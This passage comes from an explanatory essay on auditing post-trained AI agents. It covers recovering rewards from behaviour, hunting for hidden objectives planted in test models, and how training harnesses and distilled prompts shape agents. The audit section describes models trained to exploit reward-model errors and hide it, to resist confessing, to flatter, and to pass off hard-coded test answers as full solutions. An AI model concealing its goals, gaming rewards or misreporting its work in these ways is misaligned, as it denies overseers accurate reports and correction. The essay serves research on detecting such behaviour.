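Suppose training lowered the probability of refunding at once from 0.7 to 0.1 and raised the probability of looking up the order from 0.2 to 0.8. The logarithms of the new-to-old probability ratios are −1.95 and 1.39, so the model changed as if the reward for a lookup were $3.33\beta$ higher than for an immediate refund. The unknown $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in this comparison. If training stopped before reaching the optimum, the result still describes the change in behaviour but may differ from the reward the developers used.

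In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea without calculating the probabilities. They train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of responses by the earlier model. In their tests, the network's scores correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher. They then split the scores into features and look for ones that are unusually strong on known examples of reward hacking, so an auditor needs examples of the problem before the method can find its source.

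An earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), had a similar limitation. The researchers trained two very small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. The rewards they recovered classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. But they had chosen toxic outputs from before training and non-toxic ones from after it, so they had already assumed what training changed when they selected the data.

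Their results also show that behaviour only loosely determines a reward. Of the 60 rewards they recovered for the smaller model, eight performed similarly well but assigned different values, with some mainly penalising toxic sentences and others mainly favouring harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful because it offers several interpretations, but an auditor has no basis for deciding which one is true.

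More data from the same situations can't fully solve this. Rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping have the same optimal policies, so optimal behaviour can't distinguish them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data.

Rewards that differ only by shaping would still favour the same actions if the environment changed, so this ambiguity is fairly harmless for an auditor who wants to predict behaviour. The danger comes from rewards that agree only in the situations observed so far, as in the example of A, B and C. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if an agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, its behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently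 different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. An auditor can't change the discount factor of a finished model but can change its environment, for example by disabling `issue_refund` in a simulated shop and recording what the agent does instead.

Other methods try to reduce or express the uncertainty. *Learning from Failures* (2025) gives more weight to the cases that an inferred reward explains poorly. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over possible objectives, so the auditor can at least see how uncertain the objective remains given the data.

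### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers test whether audits work by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about errors in reward models, the networks that imitate human ratings during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors that its training had not rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

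Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using *sparse autoencoders*, networks that split activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective, but one failure is weak evidence that access matters. The training data also contained documents describing the errors, a clue that an auditor of an unplanned objective would probably not have.

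Asking a model whether it has a hidden objective is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives to Llama 3.3 70B, with and without such an objective planted, and the error rate was too high for real audits.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and passing off hard-coded test answers as complete solutions. Some copies learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess, giving 56 models in total.

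The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It talked to each model, used an extra tool if it had one, and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
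| Starting the model's answer for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automatic auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's weights. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often failed to use them. Tools that read activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it on those with the stronger training against confession.

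How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

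Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. For the models that hard-coded test answers, the sparse autoencoder identified a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A stronger investigator might have linked the feature to the hard-coding, so these rates reflect what one small model achieved, not a limit on audits in general.

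A success rate based on ten guesses also doesn't measure the work of checking false leads. A shop that received ten suspicions about its agent would have to investigate all of them, and up to nine could be wrong even in a run counted as successful.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) plants three objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand. It finds internal features whose most strongly activating examples name the objective, and suppressing these features reduces the objective's expression from 100% to 0%. But it ranks the features by comparing text that shows the objective with text that does not, so the results show that an auditor who already suspects the right objective can confirm it. Finding an objective without that suspicion is harder.

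### From planted to unplanned objectives

Planted objectives give auditors the known answer they need to measure how often a method succeeds, but they may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while an objective that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Someone also had to describe the planted objective in a sentence, which makes a correct guess easy to recognise, whereas a habit that grew out of several reward terms may have no such description.

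In other ways, planted objectives may be harder to find, because the developers of these test models trained them to hide their objectives. An agent that learned to repeat lookups for a bonus has no incentive to hide the habit, and an auditor could find it by counting calls.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with natural ones. It is also uncertain how closely the test models resemble ordinary models in other respects. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists five properties researchers should measure, including general chat ability and whether the model's activations look natural. According to its survey, Marks and colleagues reported only how often the target behaviour occurred.

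For these reasons, an audit that finds nothing is weak reassurance. Suppose that before the audit, the shop thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a hidden objective. If the audit would find such an objective 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 10%. If the detection rate is 22%, it falls only to about 16%. Both results assume that detection rates measured on planted objectives also apply to the shop's agent.

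A closer test would plant a flawed reward instead of a description of the objective. The shop could train one copy of a small model with the call bonus and another without it, then ask auditors who don't know the reward to work out what each copy pursues. Nobody would have written down the resulting objective in advance, and the training data wouldn't describe it. The shop could check the auditors' answers because it would know which reward had produced each copy.

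## What remains after training when the supplied structure is changed

Like reward, text supplied during post-training can change a model's weights. The same weights produce the agent's behaviour when the text is absent, so the text can still affect behaviour after it is removed. Ordinary training objectives do not control how much of this effect carries over.

Suppose the shop post-trains one copy of a small open model with "Look up the order before refunding it" in its system prompt, and another copy without that sentence. It then counts how often each copy looks up an order before refunding it. The figures are invented.

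| | Tested with the sentence | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the sentence | 98% | 95% |
| Trained without it | 93% | 80% |

Let $B(u,v)$ be the lookup rate, where $u$ is 1 if the sentence was present in training and $v$ is 1 if it is present in the test. The sentence's full effect has two parts:

$$B(1,1)-B(0,0)=\big[B(1,1)-B(1,0)\big]+\big[B(1,0)-B(0,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the finished agent loses when the auditor deletes the sentence, and the second is what stays in the weights. Here, the first is 3 points and the second is 15, so deleting the sentence reveals only 3 of the 18 points.

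The second bracket can also be negative, because an agent that has learned to rely on a text may do worse without it than an agent that never had it. Deleting the text then makes it look more useful than it was.

### Household chores with three harnesses

Kim and colleagues studied how the harness used in training affects the trained agent. They rewrote ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, so that every action is a call to one of 13 tools. For example, "Go to drawer 1" becomes `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. The agents trained on 3,553 tasks and were tested on 274.

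The least detailed of the three harnesses describes each tool in one line, such as "Move to a receptacle." The middle one also lists, after every step, the tools that would work at that moment. The most detailed one provides the same list, explains each tool's preconditions and purpose, and reports what the agent is carrying.

Kim and colleagues trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation), which adds a second advantage for each step by comparing steps that start from the same state. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing the chore and lost 0.1 for each invalid action. When every attempt in a group fails, the penalty alone determines the advantages, so early training may mainly teach the agent to write calls in the format it sees.

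| Model and algorithm | Poorest harness throughout | Richest added after training | Richest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0% | 59.6% | 69.7% |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6% | 67.6% | 82.1% |
| 7B, GRPO | 55.6% | 55.4% | 77.9% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |

Under GRPO, the 3B model with the richest harness beat the 7B model with the poorest by 14.1 points. When both had the richest harness, the 7B model led by 8.2 points.

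Adding a better harness after training recovered little of this benefit. When the 7B model was trained with GRPO on the poorest harness and then given the middle one, it scored 20.7 points lower than a model trained with the middle harness. For the richest harness, the gap was 22.5 points. With GiGPO, the gaps were only 3.4 and 4.7 points, so the loss from adding a harness late depends heavily on the training algorithm.

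One type of task, examining an object under a lamp, accounts for nearly 10 points of each of the two large gaps. The 7B model trained with GRPO on the poorest harness completed none of the 31 tasks of this type, although it had completed 18% of them before training. It still completed none when given a better harness. Models trained with either of the better harnesses completed 86%. The published spreads are often below one point and seem to come from repeated tests of a single trained model, so another training run might not show the same collapse.

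Kim and colleagues took 3B models trained on the poorest harness and trained them on a better one for another 100 steps, a fifth of the original budget. With GiGPO and the richest harness, success rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for the model trained on that harness from the start. With the middle harness, success rose only from 69.3% to 71.5%, compared with 83.2% for the model trained on it from the start. The adapted models had more training in total, so a lack of training steps cannot explain the remaining gaps.

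The harness mattered even more when the training tasks were narrow. A 7B model trained with GiGPO only on the hardest chore, putting two objects in place, succeeded in 28.8% of all test tasks with the poorest harness and 73.4% with the richest. The conference abstract by Kim and colleagues describes a harness as a prerequisite for training the smaller 3B model at all, which holds for some sets of training tasks. With the poorest harness, the 3B model learned nothing from the medium-difficulty chores but reached 56.0% success when trained on all the chores. When trained on the hardest chore alone, it learned nothing with any harness.

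In the notation above, where 1 stands for the richest harness, these experiments measure $B(0,0)$, $B(0,1)$ and $B(1,1)$. They do not measure $B(1,0)$, because no agent trained with the richest harness was tested without it. The results therefore show that adding the harness after training is a poor substitute for training with it, but not how much an agent would keep if the harness were removed.

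### Action lists that papers rarely mention

The list of working tools in the two better harnesses comes from ALFWorld's simulator, which tracks the full state of the house. Kim and colleagues disclose this and point out that in most earlier ALFWorld studies, researchers gave their agents even more help. Those agents received every feasible call with its arguments at each step, and the researchers rarely described this as an assumption.

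Giving an agent a list of the currently possible actions changes the task. An agent without the list has to work out that it must open the drawer before taking the pencil, but the list omits "take pencil" until the drawer is open. The list therefore works much like a hard restriction that a perfectly informed program updates at every step. A high score with the list shows that the agent can choose well among the possible actions, but not that it knows which actions are possible.

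The shop could build the same aid in a simulator by listing `issue_refund(4471)` only when the refund would succeed. In the real shop, nobody knows whether a refund will succeed until the payment company replies. An agent trained with the list may never have learned to check for the conditions that make a refund fail.

Some lists are legitimate, such as a list of a web page's buttons, which the page already displays. The richest harness's note of what the agent is carrying is a milder case, because ordinary code could keep it up to date by tracking the agent's earlier calls. For each line that a harness adds after a step, an auditor should record which program computes it, from what information, and whether that information will be available in deployment. ALFWorld scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers report these details.

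### Renamed and regrouped tools

Kim and colleagues also changed the tools after training but kept the chores the same. The mild change renamed the tools and their parameters, so that `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. The stronger change merged the 13 tools into five, most with a parameter that selects the operation, as in `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. In both cases the prompt described the new tools, and the agents kept the harness they had trained with.

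Renaming cost the 7B models at most 6.1 points. Regrouping did far more damage:

| Success with regrouped tools | Poorest harness | Middle | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 5.4% | 5.2% | 14.6% |
| 3B, GRPO | 5.2% | 24.3% | 60.9% |
| 3B, GiGPO | 30.8% | 56.4% | 71.0% |
| 7B, untrained | 13.5% | 26.6% | 35.8% |
| 7B, GRPO | 2.7% | 63.6% | 53.0% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 33.2% | 37.8% | 69.6% |

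The 7B model trained with GRPO on the poorest harness fell from 55.6% to 2.7% when the tools were regrouped. The untrained model scored 13.5% with the regrouped tools, so training had made the model worse at using them. The regrouped tools are not harder in themselves, since the untrained model scored only 7.4% with the original ones.

Under GiGPO, the 7B model with the richest harness lost 17.3 points, falling from 86.9% to 69.6%, while the models with the middle and poorest harnesses lost 45.2 and 47.8 points. Under GRPO, however, the middle harness protected the 7B model better than the richest one did.

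The kinds of error also differed between harnesses. The game gives one error message for a malformed call and another for a well-formed call that is impossible at that moment. After regrouping, 81.2% of the 7B GiGPO agent's calls were malformed with the poorest harness and 75.1% with the middle one. With the richest harness, 95.7% of calls were well formed, but about a third of those were impossible. The agent with the poorest harness wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, which match neither the old tools nor the new ones. It seems to have kept the general pattern of one tool per verb rather than the exact names.

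The two errors need different fixes. Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls, but it would not stop an agent from trying to take an object from a closed drawer, because that call is well-formed.

It is unclear why the richest harness protects an agent. It may encourage the model to read descriptions during training, but it also gives more help during the test, as the untrained models' scores show. Fuller descriptions cannot be the whole explanation, because a richer harness also reduced the loss in a replication in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where both harnesses had identical tool descriptions. The richer one only added a line listing the product options selected so far. The researchers trained the 3B model with a general `Click` tool, then replaced that tool with five specialised ones. Under GiGPO, success fell from 54.7% to 33.5% without the extra line and from 65.3% to 61.9%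 with it.

### The same problem with other models and training methods

*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) had already reported this kind of dependence, which it calls prompt overfitting. Models fine-tuned on one prompt format succeeded with that format and failed with others.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested agents trained by imitating recorded transcripts rather than by reinforcement. They changed only the names of actions in 16 environments, first to synonyms and then to meaningless symbols, and kept a full description of what each action does. AgentLM-70B, built on Meta's older Llama 2, scored 50.2 in WebShop with the original names, 2.3 with synonyms and 0 with symbols. In one transcript, a trained agent kept writing "click" even though the action had been renamed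 "press" and the environment listed the valid actions.

Results are more mixed when the same model is compared before and after training. On ALFWorld, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original names but lowered its average with new names from 47 to 40. In WebShop, the untrained model scored below 10 with either set of names, while the trained model scored 88.9 with the original names and about 83 with new ones, so most of the gain did not depend on the original names. Models without this training usually scored about the same when the names changed, but GPT-5 mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in WebShop when symbols replaced the names, so meaningless names can make a task harder even without this training.

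To measure the preference for old names directly, Gu and colleagues offered both names for each action and compared the numbers of calls, $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$, over $K$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{IR}=\exp\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\Big)$$

A value of 1 means no preference between the names. AgentLM-70B scored 9.9 on ALFWorld but only 0.93 on WebShop, where renaming had nearly destroyed its performance. An agent that always used the name listed first would also score about 1, because the measure averages over both listing orders, so an auditor should run the renaming test as well.

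Gu and colleagues also tracked Qwen3-8B through eight passes over its training data. In a database environment, early training raised its score with the original names but lowered its score with new ones, and later training partly reversed that drop. A team that chose its final version by the original score alone could pick one that scores lower with new names than other versions do.

### Prompts trained into the weights on purpose

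Developers sometimes want a model to absorb a text, because a long prompt costs money on every call. *Prompt distillation* trains a model to behave without the prompt as a teacher behaves with it. In the version that *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes, the student answers a request $x$ without the context $c$, and training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

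The teacher can be the same model given the prompt. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) extends the method to procedures, such as planning a solution before working it out, and removes the harness afterwards.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, asked what happens when someone puts the prompt back. These are their results for Llama 3.2 3B on multiple-choice medical questions:

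| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 60.0% | 73.2% |
| After distillation | 74.8% | 65.3% |

In an ablation on the finished model, the prompt would appear to lower the score by 9.5 points, even though the model gained nearly 15 points by learning from it. This can happen because, under the formula, training controls only what the student does without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift.

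Restoring the prompt clearly reduced accuracy in eight of the 14 combinations of model and task. In the others it made little difference or still helped, which suggests the model hadn't fully absorbed it. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model to give the same output with and without the prompt. They trained each model only once, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. Still, a shop that distils its rulebook into the weights should test the agent before adding the rulebook back as a precaution.

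Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of absorption. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained agents with skill files in their context and withdrew the files in stages until none remained. During training, they tested the agent with and without skills and kept only the files that still helped. On ALFWorld, the finished 3B agent succeeded 87.9% of the time without any skills, compared with 78.2% for a closely related agent that had trained without them. The 9.7-point difference estimates $B(1,0)-B(0,0)$, the term missing from the harness experiment. The withdrawal schedule was designed to make the agent independent of the files, so ordinary post-training may produce a smaller difference.

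Training can store supplied advice in a model's weights, but the weights cannot run a check that the harness no longer runs. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent while other models wrote skills, tools and hooks for it. The gains from the skills remained after the skills were removed, but removing the tools and hooks lowered performance by up to 7.7 points.

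Absorbed text can also leave visible traces in a model's output. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) points out that transcripts written with a skill often mention it, so training on them with the skill removed rewards the model for citing guidance that is not in its prompt. If the refund agent writes "as the checklist requires" and its prompt contains no checklist, the auditor should check whether the training data contained one.

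### Larger models and commercial harnesses

Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium-sized open models trained for bounded workflows. Some developers of larger systems report the same concern. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that depend on the order in which their training harness assembled the history, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a similar reason for training with many small harnesses. In both cases developers are explaining their own design choices, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

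In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training a 30-billion-parameter model in the ZeroClaw harness raised its score by 13.5 points there, but by only 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three raised the scores by 16.0, 9.5 and 20.3 points, respectively. These larger gains don't show better transfer to unfamiliar harnesses, because the model had trained in all three. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by reserving one harness for testing.

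There is also evidence that finished models often cope well with a new harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. Changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as running the same one again. Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. The OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another.

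This doesn't contradict the results on small models, because coding harnesses tend to offer similar basic tools and the seven models may have trained on many interfaces. But it means a drop in the score after a change of harness is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how much the score varies between identical runs.

### A persistence test

An auditor who can train a small model can combine these methods to test one part of the supplied structure, such as a tool description or a written plan.

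1. Train one copy of the model with the part and one without it, on the same tasks and with the same reward. Repeat both with a second random seed if the budget allows.
2. Test both copies, and the untrained model, with and without the part. If removing it also shortens the prompt, add a sham control.
3. Keep the tools' code the same but rename the tools, then regroup them, and update the descriptions each time.
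4. Count malformed calls, well-formed but impossible calls, and possible calls that were wrong for the task.
5. Put the original text back after any training that was meant to absorb it.
6. Rerun every version unchanged to measure the variation due to chance.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Deletion changes nothing, but the copy trained without the part behaves differently | The weights have absorbed the part |
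| Deletion changes nothing, and the copy trained without the part behaves the same | The part never mattered, or the reward taught the same habit |
| Renaming or regrouping produces malformed calls | The agent's habits are tied to the old interface |
| Regrouping produces well-formed but impossible calls | The agent reads the new schema but misjudges what is possible |
| Restoring the text makes the agent worse | Training controlled its behaviour only without the text |

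The comparison needs to include the untrained model. If the untrained model also fails with the new names, the new interface may be harder to use. If only the trained model fails, training is the more likely cause.

An auditor of a closed commercial model cannot carry out the first step but can still rename and regroup the shop's tools, because the harness controls the model's input. For example, the auditor could merge `lookup_order` and `issue_refund` into one tool with an `action` parameter, then run the refund agent in a simulated shop. A rise in malformed calls would reveal a dependence on the old interface, but not whether it came from post-training or from examples of similar tools in the pretraining data.
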